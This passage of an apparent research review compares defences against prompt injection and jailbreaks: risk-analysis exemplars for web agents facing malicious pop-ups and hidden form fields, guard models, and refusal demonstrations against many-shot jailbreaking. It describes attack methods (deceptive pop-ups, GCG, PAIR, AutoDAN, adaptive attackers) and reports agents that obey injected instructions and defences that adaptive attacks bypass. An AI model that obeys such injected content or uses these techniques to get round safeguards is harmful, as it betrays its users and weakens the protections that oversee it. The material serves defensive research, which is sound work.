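| Advertisements only | not tested | not tested | 0 |

All six cells that would measure transfer are empty. The filled cells for hidden fields and advertisements are hard to interpret because it is unclear whether each agent saw only the three exemplars for its own attack or all nine. If each agent saw all nine, those two results belong in a separate row for the full set, and the effect of hidden-field exemplars on their own is unknown.

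Testing pop-up exemplars against hidden fields would not take much work. It would mean rewriting the exemplars in SeeAct's format and rerunning the same 171 steps. A test of that size would have a better than 80% chance of detecting a fall of 15 percentage points. It would also need a control that combines benign exemplars with a request for a risk analysis, because writing the analysis might by itself make the agent more careful.

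Pop-ups and hidden fields differ in mechanism as well as channel, so isolating the effect of the channel would take a second test. The exemplars could show a false form field that is visible on the page, and the agent could then face the same field made invisible. Only the channel would change between the exemplars and the test.

### Do models learn from the pictures in their examples?

If the model learns mainly from the written response in an example, it could pick up a general rule, such as leaving alone anything the task does not require, and might apply it to HTML. If it learns mainly from the screenshot, it is more likely to learn what fake windows look like.

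Earlier research found that the text in examples mattered more than the images, and that corrupting the text could make performance much worse (*Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?*, 2023). *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2025) measured which parts of the examples the models attended to, and found that they concentrated on the text and made little use of the images. It also found that training a model to follow instructions can make it rely less on examples.

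More recent evidence is more favourable to images. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, argue that many earlier tests used tasks a model could solve from the text alone. They tested models on images that contradict what the models learned in training, such as a peacock with three legs. When asked how many legs are visible, a model often answers two, because birds have two legs. The researchers then added other pictures to the prompt, each with its correct answer.

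Sixteen such examples raised accuracy on the contradictory images by 27.2 percentage points for the largest Qwen3-VL model (235 billion parameters) and by 15.1 points for the 32-billion version. Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed, so these two models had learned more than the format of the answer. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained much less. Shuffling the answers in their examples made little difference, which suggests that they hardly used the examples' content.

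Large models can therefore learn to look more carefully at an image, though the strongest results came from many more than three examples. The study also found that examples helped models use an ability they already had but did not reliably improve a weak one. When the task was to count between 8 and 16 simple shapes, examples lowered accuracy for some numbers.

The hidden field is a severe case of this limit. SeeAct's second stage lacks the information needed to identify the real field, which no number of examples can supply. Examples can at most teach the agent to be suspicious and choose neither field, so the low ASR doesn't show that it learned to find the right one.

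Yang and colleagues could have tested whether the screenshots in their exemplars matter by replacing them with blank images and leaving the text unchanged. A low attack success rate would have shown that the screenshots contributed little, and given more reason to expect the defence to work on HTML.

### The same attack in two channels

Guard models allow a more direct comparison of text and images. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 detectors on text and images from the same attacks. Two of the detectors use GPT-4o, one for text and one for images. Of the 216 malicious pop-ups, GPT-4o recognised 2 from their text and 163 from a screenshot. Liu and colleagues explain this gap by noting that the pop-up's other text obscures its instruction, while the window visibly changes the page.

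Hidden fields gave a different pattern. GPT-4o recognised 92% of the fields containing an explicit instruction from the text and 78% from screenshots, but every text detector missed all the fields without one. The detectors relied heavily on finding text that reads like a command. After the researchers rewrote a set of malicious forum posts and issue reports to remove explicit commands, GPT-4o's detection rate on the text fell from 70% to 36%.

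These results make it less likely that a defence learned from pop-ups transfers easily to hidden fields. An agent can recognise a pop-up by the window covering the page, but a hidden field's wording is the only clue to it, if anything is. Learning to look for a window does not necessarily teach an agent to check wording. SeeAct's first stage also could not detect the hidden field, because it sees only a screenshot, where the field does not appear.

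Liu and colleagues also trained simple detectors on one attack each and tested them on the rest, reporting the results in a table much like the empty one above. A text detector trained on malicious posts caught 90% of those attacks but none of any other type. Some image detectors did better on attacks they had not seen, but one image detector trained this way flagged about 20% of harmless screenshots. These detectors are far simpler than the large model inside an agent, which may generalise better from an example. Still, the results show that a defence can fail completely on attacks it was not trained on.

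The channel also affects whether a model obeys an instruction. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six models two contradictory instructions, such as to answer in French and to answer in German, with one written as text and the other shown in an image. The models were between 2 and 300 times as likely to follow the text. They could read the images, and when given only one instruction, they followed it almost every time in either form. The researchers attribute the gap to training, in which models learn to follow instructions mainly from text and to treat images as things to describe.

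They used this gap to build a defence that converts all untrusted text into an image before the model reads it. They tested it with fixed attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools such as email and banking services. The attack success rate fell from 29.2% to 7.7% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 90.0% to 49.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Attackers who adapted to the defence, including seven human experts, succeeded more often. On banking tasks, their combined attacks succeeded in 31.0% of cases against GPT-5.4 mini with the defence, compared with 83.3% without it. On ordinary software engineering tasks, the defence lowered two models' scores by 9 to 10 percentage points and did not lower a third's.

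This defence does not protect against attacks that are already images, such as pop-ups, so it cannot replace exemplars for an agent that operates a screen. It is relevant here because the same words influenced models more as text than as images. If that also holds for misleading labels, which are less direct than commands, a hidden field is a harder test than a pop-up with the same message. The gap between text and images may shrink as models change. It was largely absent before instruction training, and further training on harmless instructions in images reduced it.

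### Defences that make text attacks more successful

An exemplar for the wrong attack might do nothing, or it could do harm. In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested six defences on agents that use banking tools and read malicious instructions in the tools' results. None of the defences used exemplars, but they included a written warning, a reminder of the user's task, and "spotlighting", which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it.

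All six defences increased the share of cases in which the attacker took control of Qwen-3-14B. The share was 81.9% with no defence, 86.3% with a warning and 88.7% with spotlighting. Each figure comes from 576 cases, so the increase with spotlighting is unlikely to be noise, but the smallest of the six increases, about one percentage point, could be. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the added material distracts the model. With no defence, the attacker already controlled the other two models in more than 97% of cases, which left little room for an increase.

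The hardened instructions that Nguyen and colleagues tested cut the ASR of text injections by about three-quarters, though on other models and against other attacks. But some written defences may backfire, so a developer should not assume that adding one is harmless. The instruction that accompanied 17 more successful thefts from copied fields also suggests this risk.

Pop-up exemplars could make an agent more likely to choose a hidden field. A page with an invisible field looks normal, so the agent might repeat the statement in the benign exemplars that nothing is atypical, then choose the false field with that statement already in its context. Nobody knows how often this would happen, but tests to fill the empty cells in the table could show increases in ASR as well as reductions.

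## New pop-ups, two kinds of agent and an attacker who knows the examples

All the results so far for risk-analysis exemplars come from Yang and colleagues, who devised the method. Zhang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested it independently in AdaptiveVPI, their 2026 benchmark of attacks on web agents. They used a newer model, wrote pop-ups that look like ordinary notices, and compared two kinds of agent. Four exemplars cut the attack's success rate by more than half on an agent that sees only screenshots, but made no difference on an agent that also receives a list of the page's elements. An attacker who could read the exemplars reversed more than half of the reduction on the screenshot-only agent.

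### The test pages and the three measures

The benchmark covers ten websites, including Amazon, the BBC and Care.com, with one everyday task for each, such as summarising the day's news. Each test page shows a picture of the website with a pop-up over it. The benchmark uses six pop-ups, two for each of three familiar situations: a check that the visitor is human, an invitation to sign in, and a request for permission (to send notifications or add a browser extension).

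Clicking the pop-up's button downloads a file, opens the attacker's sign-in page, or opens a page where the attacker asks for further permission. Every pop-up appears with every outcome on every website, which makes 180 pages (10 × 6 × 3). Each agent visited each page three times, giving 540 runs for each defence.

These pop-ups are harder to recognise than the ones in the 2025 experiments, which displayed a direct instruction to click. Legitimate websites often ask visitors to sign in or confirm that they are human, and the button's harmful destination appears only in the HTML.

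Zhang and colleagues give the three stages of an attack names and exact criteria:

- Diversion: the agent reaches the attacker's page.
- Engagement: the agent tries to interact with that page, for example by clicking or typing. A click on empty space counts.
- Compromise: the agent requests the file, types any text on the sign-in page, or grants the permission.

A download doesn't need an attacker's page, so diversion and engagement cover only the other 360 runs, while compromise covers all 540. All three measures come from logs of addresses, actions and requests, so they don't depend on a judge model.

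Separating the stages of an attack helps distinguish an agent that is protected against it from one that is incapable of carrying it out. In *WASP*, another benchmark for web agents, attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often failed to complete the attacker's goal. Counting only completed attacks would have made those agents look safer than they were.

### Results for the two agents

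Both agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows the results for the original pop-ups, before any attacker adapted them.

| Agent | Defence | Diversion | Engagement | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot only | None | 93.3% | 93.3% | 92.0% |
| Screenshot only | Four exemplars | 52.8% | 52.8% | 36.9% |
| Browser-use | None | 100.0% | 84.7% | 89.3% |
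| Browser-use | Four exemplars | 100.0% | 87.2% | 90.9% |

On the screenshot-only agent, the number of compromised runs fell 60%, from 497 to 199. On the browser-use agent, it rose from 482 to 491, a change small enough to be noise. The 60% reduction is not directly comparable with the 91% reduction in the 2025 pop-up tests, because Yang and colleagues counted clicks per step and Zhang and colleagues counted completed attacks per run.

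The rates are fairly precise for these 180 pages. But the pages all use the same six notices, so the sample of attacks is much smaller than the 540 runs might suggest.

The exemplars stopped some attacks before the agent reached the attacker's page and others after it had interacted with the page. In the 360 runs with such a page, the undefended screenshot-only agent failed to reach it in 24 and completed the attack in the other 336. With exemplars, the same agent failed to reach the page in 170 runs, interacted with it without completing the attack in 70, and completed the attack in 120.

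According to Zhang and colleagues, the exemplars led the agent to dismiss the notification and browser-extension pop-ups. That can explain at most 120 of the 170 runs that never reached the attacker's page, because those two pop-ups appeared in only 120 of the 360 runs. At least 50 of the 170 therefore involved one of the other four pop-ups. The paper breaks down compromise by pop-up and outcome, but each figure is an average over all the defences, such as the 91.1% for human-verification pop-ups on the screenshot-only agent. The figures therefore don't show which pop-ups the exemplars handled best.

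The agent may also avoid the attack and still not do what the user asked. The website behind the pop-up is only a picture, so AdaptiveVPI cannot show whether the agent would have gone back to work. A run on the screenshot-only agent ends when the agent repeats the same action four times, so some of the 170 runs may have ended because the agent was stuck.

Even a finished task would not prove that an agent was safe. *DIBench* (Hu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested phone agents that choose between items such as products or hotels. On commercial apps, deceptive content in a listing made agents more likely to choose an item at all. The share of runs with a choice rose from 42.0% to 72.4%, but in 45.8% of runs the content steered the agent to the attacker's item.

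### Older pop-ups with explicit instructions

Zhang and colleagues also tested the defences on pop-ups from *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark of 306 test pages. The pages imitate Amazon, Booking.com, the BBC, Messenger and an email service. Each displays text that openly tells the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a private file and uploading it. Three language models judged by majority vote whether the agent attempted the harmful task and whether it completed it.

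Most browser-use agents did little to resist the attacks. With GPT-5, the agent attempted the attacker's task on every Amazon, Booking.com and BBC page and completed it on 84% to 97% of them. Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed all the attacks on Amazon pages as a browser-use agent, but only 31.7% as a computer-use agent in Anthropic's own framework. On Messenger, it completed 16.7% as a browser-use agent and 46.2% as a computer-use agent. The two set-ups had different test cases, and Anthropic's framework included extra safeguards, so these figures do not show that either interface is safer in general.

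The results also suggest that a plausible notice is dangerous because an agent is more likely to attempt a harmful task that resembles the user's. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the injected task in 96.67% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, compared with 16.67% when the user asked for a summary. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to this resemblance, since both replying and the injected task involve sending messages.

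AdaptiveVPI reran the explicit pop-ups, and examples again helped only the agent that works from screenshots alone. The test recorded just the agent's first click on each page. Across 234 pages, examples cut the share of first clicks that landed inside the pop-up but not on its close button from 71.8% to 53.4%. On the 52 pages with a download button, the compromise rate fell from 82.7% to zero.

The zero is less reassuring than it looks, because on 18 of those 52 pages the agent still clicked inside the pop-up but missed the download button, and nobody recorded where it would have clicked next. Across all 234 pages, more than half of the first clicks went to the pop-up, even though its text was openly malicious.

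Exemplars barely changed the browser-use agent's results. The attempt rate was 98.8% without them and 98.2% with them, and the compromise rate was 35.1% without them and 36.3% with them. The compromise rate was low in both cases because the agent rarely finished attacks that required several steps. Four of the other defences reduced both rates to zero on the same pages.

### Why the exemplars may have failed on the browser-use agent

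Zhang and colleagues do not explain this failure. They warn that the two agents saw the pages in different window sizes and with different sign-in layouts, so the interface may not be the only cause. The explanations that follow are conjecture.

The list of elements may have made the pop-up seem more legitimate. As the paper describes it, each entry contains a number, a role and a label, but not the address that a button opens. The list therefore could not expose the attack, and it showed the attacker's button in the same form as every other control. Models also tend to follow text more readily than images, so a neutral entry in the list could have outweighed a suspicious window in the screenshot.

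However, exemplars did protect the agents that Yang and colleagues tested, which also received text about the page. Receiving page elements therefore does not by itself make exemplars useless.

The format of the exemplars is a more likely cause. Zhang and colleagues do not describe how they formatted their four exemplars for either agent. If the browser-use software required its own response format, the model may never have written a risk analysis. The results for explicit pop-ups, which openly state their purpose, fit this explanation. An agent that had learned anything from the exemplars should have improved against these attacks, but this one behaved as if it had no exemplars. Checking its recorded responses for a risk analysis would quickly test this explanation.

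Model size may also matter, since the smaller Qwen3-VL models gained little from examples in the tests by Wang, Wu and colleagues. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same small model did benefit from examples when its only input was screenshots.

Zhang and colleagues also took the adapted pages that had succeeded against Qwen despite the exemplars and tried them on two other open models, Gemma-4-12B-it and Muse-Glimmer-30B. The results make it less likely that the contrast is specific to one model.

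| Model | Agent | Compromise without exemplars | Compromise with exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B-it | Screenshot only | 99.2% | 92.0% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | Screenshot only | 97.7% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-4-12B-it | Browser-use | 83.2% | 83.6% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | Browser-use | 96.2% | 95.7% |

The exemplars reduced compromise on both screenshot-only agents and had almost no effect on either browser-use agent. The reductions are modest, but every page in this test had already compromised the Qwen agent in at least two of three runs despite the exemplars. The exemplars would probably have done better on an unselected set of pages. The interface could explain the repeated difference between the two kinds of agent, but so could a fault in how the exemplars reached the browser-use agents, because all three models would have shared that fault.

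### An attacker who has read the exemplars

In the adaptive test, the attacker was a language model with access to the exemplars. It revised the pop-up's wording and the page backgrounds, and received the agent's response and actions after each attempt. Zhang and colleagues then tested the resulting page in three new runs.

After the attacker adapted, the compromise rate rose from 36.9% to 69.8% on the screenshot-only agent and from 90.9% to 95.2% on the browser-use agent. The exemplars still gave the screenshot-only agent some protection. The paper has no adaptive result for an undefended agent, but the same search reached a compromise rate of about 99% against agents with written instructions, which did not protect them. Exemplars had the lowest compromise rate after adaptation of the ten defences on the screenshot-only agent.

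The attacker gained both knowledge of the exemplars and repeated attempts with feedback, and the experiment does not separate their effects. An attacker who had never seen the exemplars might have done nearly as well by trial and error. If so, keeping the exemplars secret would not help much. A simple control would give one attacker the exemplars and another only the agent's responses, with the same number of attempts.

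Most of the remaining protection was against one outcome. The table shows how many of the screenshot-only agent's 180 runs for each outcome were compromised. Most of the numbers are derived from the published percentages by subtraction.

| Outcome | No defence, original pop-ups | Exemplars, adapted pop-ups |
|---|---|---|
| File download | 161 (89%) | 142 (79%) |
| Text typed on the sign-in page | 175 (97%) | 84 (47%) |
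| Permission granted | 161 (89%) | 151 (84%) |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the low rate on sign-in pages (46.7%) to the exemplars, which had shown the agent refusing to enter credentials. The data support this explanation. Sign-in attacks succeeded more often than the other two against the undefended agent, so they were not inherently difficult. They also averaged about 95% success against the other nine defences after adaptation.

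Where the agent stopped fits the same explanation. In 85 runs after adaptation, it interacted with the attacker's page but did not complete the attack, and at least 56 of these runs must have been on sign-in pages. In those runs the agent missed the deception and clicked through the pop-up, but stopped before typing. It seems to have learned a specific rule about credentials from the exemplars more reliably than a general ability to recognise false notices.

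This is evidence that protection depends on what the exemplars demonstrate, which matches the difference between coverage and transfer in the 2025 tests. But it is not a controlled comparison, which would require removing the refusals from the exemplars and checking whether the protection on sign-in pages disappeared.

The rule against credentials may also be weaker than it appears from the 46.7% result. In the test, the attacker could change the background of the sign-in page but not its text or form. A real attacker controls the whole page and could present the request differently. But the same restriction applied to the permission page, where the exemplars gave little protection, so it does not explain why the two outcomes differed.

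A rule of this kind has a drawback that AdaptiveVPI does not measure. Some users want an agent to sign in for them, and an agent that never enters credentials would fail those tasks. To be useful, the exemplars would also need to show the agent completing the form on a legitimate sign-in page.

### Instructions, guards and a retrained detector

The same pages allow a comparison with other defences. All the figures below are rates of compromise.

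| Defence | Screenshot only, original | Screenshot only, adapted | Browser-use, original | Browser-use, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | not reported | 89.3% | not reported |
| Instruction to ignore pop-ups | 98.7% | 99.3% | 91.9% | 94.8% |
| Risk-analysis exemplars | 36.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| SnapGuard | 24.3% | 78.3% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction | 60.9% | 88.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
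| WARD-2B | 91.5% | 96.1% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| WARD-2B, retrained on these attacks | 0.0% | not reported | 0.0% | not reported |

Zhang and colleagues tried three written instructions from earlier studies, and none reduced compromise on either agent. On the screenshot-only agent, compromise rates were higher with each of the three than with no defence. With the instruction to ignore pop-ups, compromised runs rose from 497 to 533, an increase that is probably not due to chance. They did not report testing a reminder repeated after every screenshot, which worked much better in INFUSE.

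Instructions have also performed poorly in other tests. Cao and colleagues found that a defensive system prompt lowered some models' rates and raised others', with no significant effect overall. *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (2025) reports only limited reductions on two other open models, and reminders protected phone agents inconsistently in Hu and colleagues' tests. The exemplars' result on the screenshot-only agent is therefore better than these tests would lead one to expect from a short piece of advice in the prompt.

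SnapGuard, a detector that looks at screenshots, performed best against the original pop-ups among the defences not retrained for them. But nearly all its alarms came from a check of the screen's visual complexity, and the test pages often looked unusually plain. Most of the protection disappeared once the attacker could change the background. An agent's few-shot examples could contain an equally superficial clue, such as a characteristic colour or phrase, and a test on similar pop-ups would not reveal it.

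DeAction is a guard model that checks whether each proposed action fits the user's task. It was the most resistant defence on the browser-use agent after the attacker adapted, but it also raised many false alarms. In 60 runs on harmless pages, it stopped the browser-use agent 43 times and the screenshot-only agent 5 times. Half of those runs used pages with no pop-up, and the rest used pages with an ordinary cookie banner.

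WARD-2B is a small vision-language model that classifies pages as malicious or harmless. It stopped every explicit pop-up on the browser-use agent but barely affected the ordinary-looking ones. After Zhang and colleagues retrained it on their own attack pages, the compromise rate fell to zero on both agents.

Retraining also made the detector flag many more harmless pop-ups. The researchers replaced the malicious notices with legitimate ones and removed the harmful outcomes. On these pages, retraining raised the false alarm rate from 1.1% to 38.9% for the screenshot-only agent and from 1.1% to 76.7% for the browser-use agent. On harmless pop-ups in the style of VPI-Bench, the rate rose from zero to 45.6% and 42.1%, respectively. So many false alarms would make an agent very frustrating to use.

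The zero was also measured on the kind of attack that the detector had just trained on. The paper does not report a test with an attacker adapting again to the retrained detector, so there is no evidence that the detector would withstand one.

Exemplars could have the same fault as this detector. Zhang and colleagues measured false alarms only for detectors and guards, because an agent with exemplars raises no alarm when it ignores something. Running that agent on the same legitimate notices would show how often it wrongly dismissed them. Without that figure, it is unclear whether the fall to 36.9% came from better judgement or greater suspicion.

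### How much a stronger attacker might achieve

The adaptive attacker in AdaptiveVPI was fairly weak. It used the same 8-billion-parameter model as the agent and had only about ten attempts per page, so Zhang and colleagues say their rates are not upper bounds.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used far more powerful attacks against 12 defences for text-based models and agents. They argue that an attacker should know the defence and have plenty of computing power, because the test is meant to show whether a defence can be broken. Their methods included reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model improves with practice, and an evolutionary search that repeatedly revised the most promising attacks. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

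The attacks bypassed all 12 defences, with success rates above 90% against most of them. The originally reported rates were near zero for most of the defences. Human attackers succeeded in every scenario they tried, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected subset.

None of the 12 defences used exemplars, but two groups are similar to defences that do. The first adds text to the prompt. Marking off parts of the input with special symbols, or repeating the user's request after the untrusted text, cut the ASR to as little as 1% against fixed attacks, but the adaptive search raised it above 95% for both. The second group trains a model on examples of attacks. One of these, MetaSecAlign, had an ASR of 2% on a standard set of attacks and 96% under adaptive search. Nasr and colleagues conclude that learning from a fixed set of attacks does not generalise to an attacker who can invent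 new ones.

Risk-analysis exemplars resemble both groups of defences, since they are text in the prompt and they teach from a fixed set of attacks. This is a good reason to expect a stronger attacker to raise the 69.8% further. But the comparison is indirect, because those defences protected text-based systems against an attacker who could write almost anything, while AdaptiveVPI's attacker was limited to a short notice with a single button.

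Two other studies of text-based agents also found large gaps between fixed and adaptive tests. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, bypassed eight defences, with success rates consistently above 50%. The attacker in *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) had much less information, since it did not know which defence the agent had and could observe only whether an attack worked. The PIGuard detector had blocked every fixed attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent, but this attacker still reached an ASR of 28.0% against it.

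That result suggests that a defence can fail against an attacker who has never seen it. Knowing the defence can still help the attacker. Nasr and colleagues tested MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time with a harmless task and checks whether it takes the same actions. Their search succeeded in 76% of cases without knowledge of the defence and in 95% with it.

Some defences held up in the AutoDojo tests. Of the five that had almost completely stopped the fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini, only Progent, which limits the actions an agent may take, also withstood the adaptive ones. Exemplars depend on the model recognising an attack at every step and on every page, and Progent does not.

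## Refusal examples in chat models: why a few can suffice and where they must stand

Few-shot defences began with chat models, where the right response to an attack is usually a refusal. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) placed one or two harmful requests, each followed by a refusal, before the user's message. Fewer jailbreaks then succeeded. The paper also offers a mathematical argument for why so few examples should be enough. Later experiments suggest that the argument omits an important factor, the position of the examples in the prompt.

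### The first tests, with one and two refusals

Wei and colleagues made each refusal exemplar by sending a model a request from AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful requests, and pairing the request with the model's refusal. The developer puts these pairs at the start of every conversation. The exemplars contain no jailbreaks, so the model has to generalise from refusing undisguised requests to refusing ones that an attacker has disguised.

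The tests covered four models and three attacks. GCG adds a computer-generated string to the request, PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly, and AutoDAN evolves a passage of text that is placed before the request. Each cell below gives the attack success rate (ASR) with zero, one and two exemplars.

| Attack | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
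| GCG, tuned on other models | 60%, 12%, 4% | 21%, 0%, 0% | 35%, 22%, 21% | 1%, 0%, 0% |
| PAIR | 59%, 51%, 48% | 26%, 16%, 2% | 43%, 14%, 12% | 20%, 8%, 2% |
| GCG, tuned on the defended model | 95%, 81%, 75% | 38%, 26%, 20% | 63%, 38%, 24% | not tested |
| AutoDAN, tuned on the defended model | 91%, 86%, 81% | 54%, 36%, 27% | 55%, 47%, 23% | not tested |

Averaged over the first two rows, the attack success rate (ASR) was 33% with no refusal examples, 15% with one and 11% with two, so most of the benefit came from the first example. A written reminder to be safe lowered the rate only to 26%. The benefit of the examples varied widely by attack and model. Two examples stopped almost all transferred GCG attacks on Vicuna but barely affected PAIR on the same model, while on Qwen they did better against PAIR. Refusal examples can also fail against a new kind of jailbreak.

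In the last two rows, the attacker tuned the attack with the exemplars already in the prompt. The average ASR fell from 66% to 52% with one exemplar and 42% with two. The second exemplar helped nearly as much as the first, but the attacks still succeeded often, and they might have succeeded more often with more than 100 rounds of tuning.

The exemplars added at most 2% to the running time and hardly changed the scores of Vicuna and GPT-4 on two tests of general ability. Neither test focuses on harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the results provide little evidence about over-refusal (refusing requests the model should answer).

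### A theorem about the number of examples

Wei and colleagues explain these results by treating a model as a mixture of two components, one that gives harmful answers and one that gives safe ones. For any answer a to a request q,

P(a | q) = λ P_H(a | q) + (1 − λ) P_S(a | q).

Here P is the probability that the whole model gives the answer, and P_H and P_S are the probabilities under the harmful and safe components. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, is the harmful component's share of the mixture. Safety training makes λ small but probably not zero.

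The theorem needs three assumptions:

- Both components find any given request equally likely, so only the answers in the exemplars are evidence about which component is at work.
- Earlier conversation does not change how either component answers the current request. Exemplars can therefore change the weights of the components but not the components themselves.
- The components are distinguishable. The safe component's preferred answer to a harmful request is more than e^Δ times as likely under the safe component as under the harmful one, where Δ is a positive number. The same holds in reverse for the harmful component's preferred answer.

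Each answer has a harmfulness between 0 and 1, and the risk of a prompt is the average harmfulness of the answers it produces. Let k be the number of refusal exemplars and ε the excess risk the developer will tolerate. The theorem states that the model's risk will be at most ε above that of the safe component if

k ≥ (1/Δ) × [ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε)].

If an attacker supplies harmful exemplars and wants to bring the risk within ε of the harmful component's, the middle term becomes ln(1/λ). This is large when λ is small, so corrupting a well-trained model should take more exemplars than protecting it. With illustrative values of λ = 0.01, Δ = 2 and ε = 0.05, the defender needs two exemplars (the formula gives 1.85) and the attacker needs five (4.15).

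A few examples can suffice because the number needed depends on logarithms. Making ε ten times smaller adds only ln 10 ≈ 2.3 inside the brackets, which at Δ = 2 means a little over one more example.

But the theorem doesn't explain the experiments very well. In the illustration, the harmful component has a weight of only 1% before the developer adds any exemplars, so the excess risk is already below 0.05 and the model needs none. The formula gives a sufficient number of exemplars, which may be far more than necessary. The illustration also describes a model that would have refused anyway, whereas Vicuna under attack complied about 60% of the time.

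The theorem also does not account for jailbreaks. Under its first assumption, the wording of a request cannot shift the weights, yet a jailbreak seems to work by shifting the model towards compliance. If a jailbreak instead makes the safe component give harmful answers, that component's risk rises, and no number of exemplars can bring the model's risk below that level.

### How three examples can change the odds

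A simpler version of the argument, with illustrative numbers, starts from a model that is already under attack. Suppose the jailbreak has left the odds that the model's next answer follows a safe pattern rather than a compliant one at 1 to 20. Each refusal exemplar is eight times as likely under the safe pattern as under the compliant one. By Bayes' rule, each exemplar multiplies the odds of the safe pattern by 8.

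| Refusal exemplars | Odds, safe to compliant | Probability of the safe pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 20 | 4.8% |
| 1 | 8 to 20 | 28.6% |
| 2 | 64 to 20 | 76.2% |
| 3 | 512 to 20 | 96.2% |

The third exemplar raises the probability of the safe pattern above 95%. Reaching 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, from starting odds of 1 to 20 means multiplying the odds by 19 × 20 = 380. Each exemplar multiplies them by 8, so this takes ln 380 / ln 8, or about 2.86, exemplars.

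The number of exemplars needed depends heavily on how much each one multiplies the odds. If each only doubled them, the model would need nine exemplars, and if each multiplied them by 380, it would need one. The calculated answer of three is close to the number that worked for agents facing familiar pop-ups, but this match is not evidence for the calculation, because the starting odds and the multiplier were free choices.

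An attacker can also add exemplars. These hostile exemplars show the model complying with harmful requests, which lowers the odds of refusal. If each one divides the odds by 8, it cancels one refusal, and the developer needs three more refusals than the attacker has hostile exemplars, or 35 against 32 and 259 against 256. If each one only halves the odds, the developer needs 14 refusals against 32 hostile exemplars and 89 against 256. In both cases, the number of refusals needed grows linearly with the number of hostile exemplars.

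The calculation also implies that order doesn't matter. Multiplying by 8 and then dividing by 2 gives the same result as dividing first, so a refusal at the start of the prompt should work as well as one at the end.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which the assistant answers harmful questions, then asks the question they want answered. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) describes this as a general weakness of large models with long context windows, seen in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta. The paper also confirms, on Llama 3.1 8B, an earlier finding that the attack strengthens according to a power law as the number of examples grows. The attack's strength is measured by the negative log-likelihood of the harmful answer, which is lower when the answer is more probable. Each doubling of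 the number of examples lowers this measure by about the same proportion, so later examples add less than early ones but the attack keeps getting stronger.

In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) trained models to suppress a behaviour, then used examples in the prompt to bring it back. A formula based on Bayesian updating accurately predicted when the behaviour would return, which gives some support to the idea that models weigh examples as evidence. The formula is more flexible than a fixed ratio of 8 because it has separate terms for the starting probabilities and for how efficiently the model learns from each example.

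In a small test on Vicuna, Wei and colleagues set the two kinds of example against each other, placing the developer's refusals before the attacker's examples.

| Refusal exemplars | 1 hostile exemplar | 5 hostile exemplars | 10 hostile exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 45% | 87% |
| One | 2% | 38% | 59% |
| Two | 1% | 36% | 56% |

As the counting argument predicts, a fixed number of refusals left a higher ASR when the attacker used more exemplars. But the refusals did not all reduce the odds of a successful attack by the same factor. The first divided the odds by about 4.3, 1.3 and 4.6 in the three columns, and the second by 2.0, 1.1 and 1.1. These figures are averages over many requests, so they may not match the odds for any single request. Still, if every refusal carried the same weight, the second should have lowered the ASR by much more than two or three percentage points.

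Wei and colleagues noted that a developer could also put the refusals after the existing conversation. They did not test this placement, but it turned out to be the more promising one.

### One refusal, placed last

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, used the same single refusal example for every model and attack. It was a short question about getting round security checks, followed by a two-sentence refusal. They placed it after the user's question, so the model read the hostile examples, the question and then the refusal example before writing its answer.

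With this defence, the attack success rate stayed below 4.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, 3.5% for Qwen2.5 7B, 2.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5% for DeepSeek-V3 as the number of hostile examples rose from 32 to 256. Without it, Qwen's rate rose from 22.0% to 39.5% over the same range, and the rates for Gemini and DeepSeek reached 10.7% and 12.1%. The defence did not have to grow with the attack, which contradicts the counting prediction in this case.

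Moving the exemplar made a very large difference to how often the many-shot attack succeeded. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on Llama 3.1 8B for requests from AdvBench and from HarmBench, a similar collection.

| Position of the refusal exemplar | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| No exemplar | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| Before the hostile exemplars | 58.0% | 69.0% |
| Among the hostile exemplars | 42.5% | 51.2% |
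| After the user's question | 4.2% | 4.5% |

All three positions used the same exemplar, so the number of examples cannot explain the difference. The paper's comparison with ordinary refusal exemplars supports this. Ten of them lowered Llama's rate on HarmBench only from 63.5% to 55.0%, little better than one exemplar at the start.

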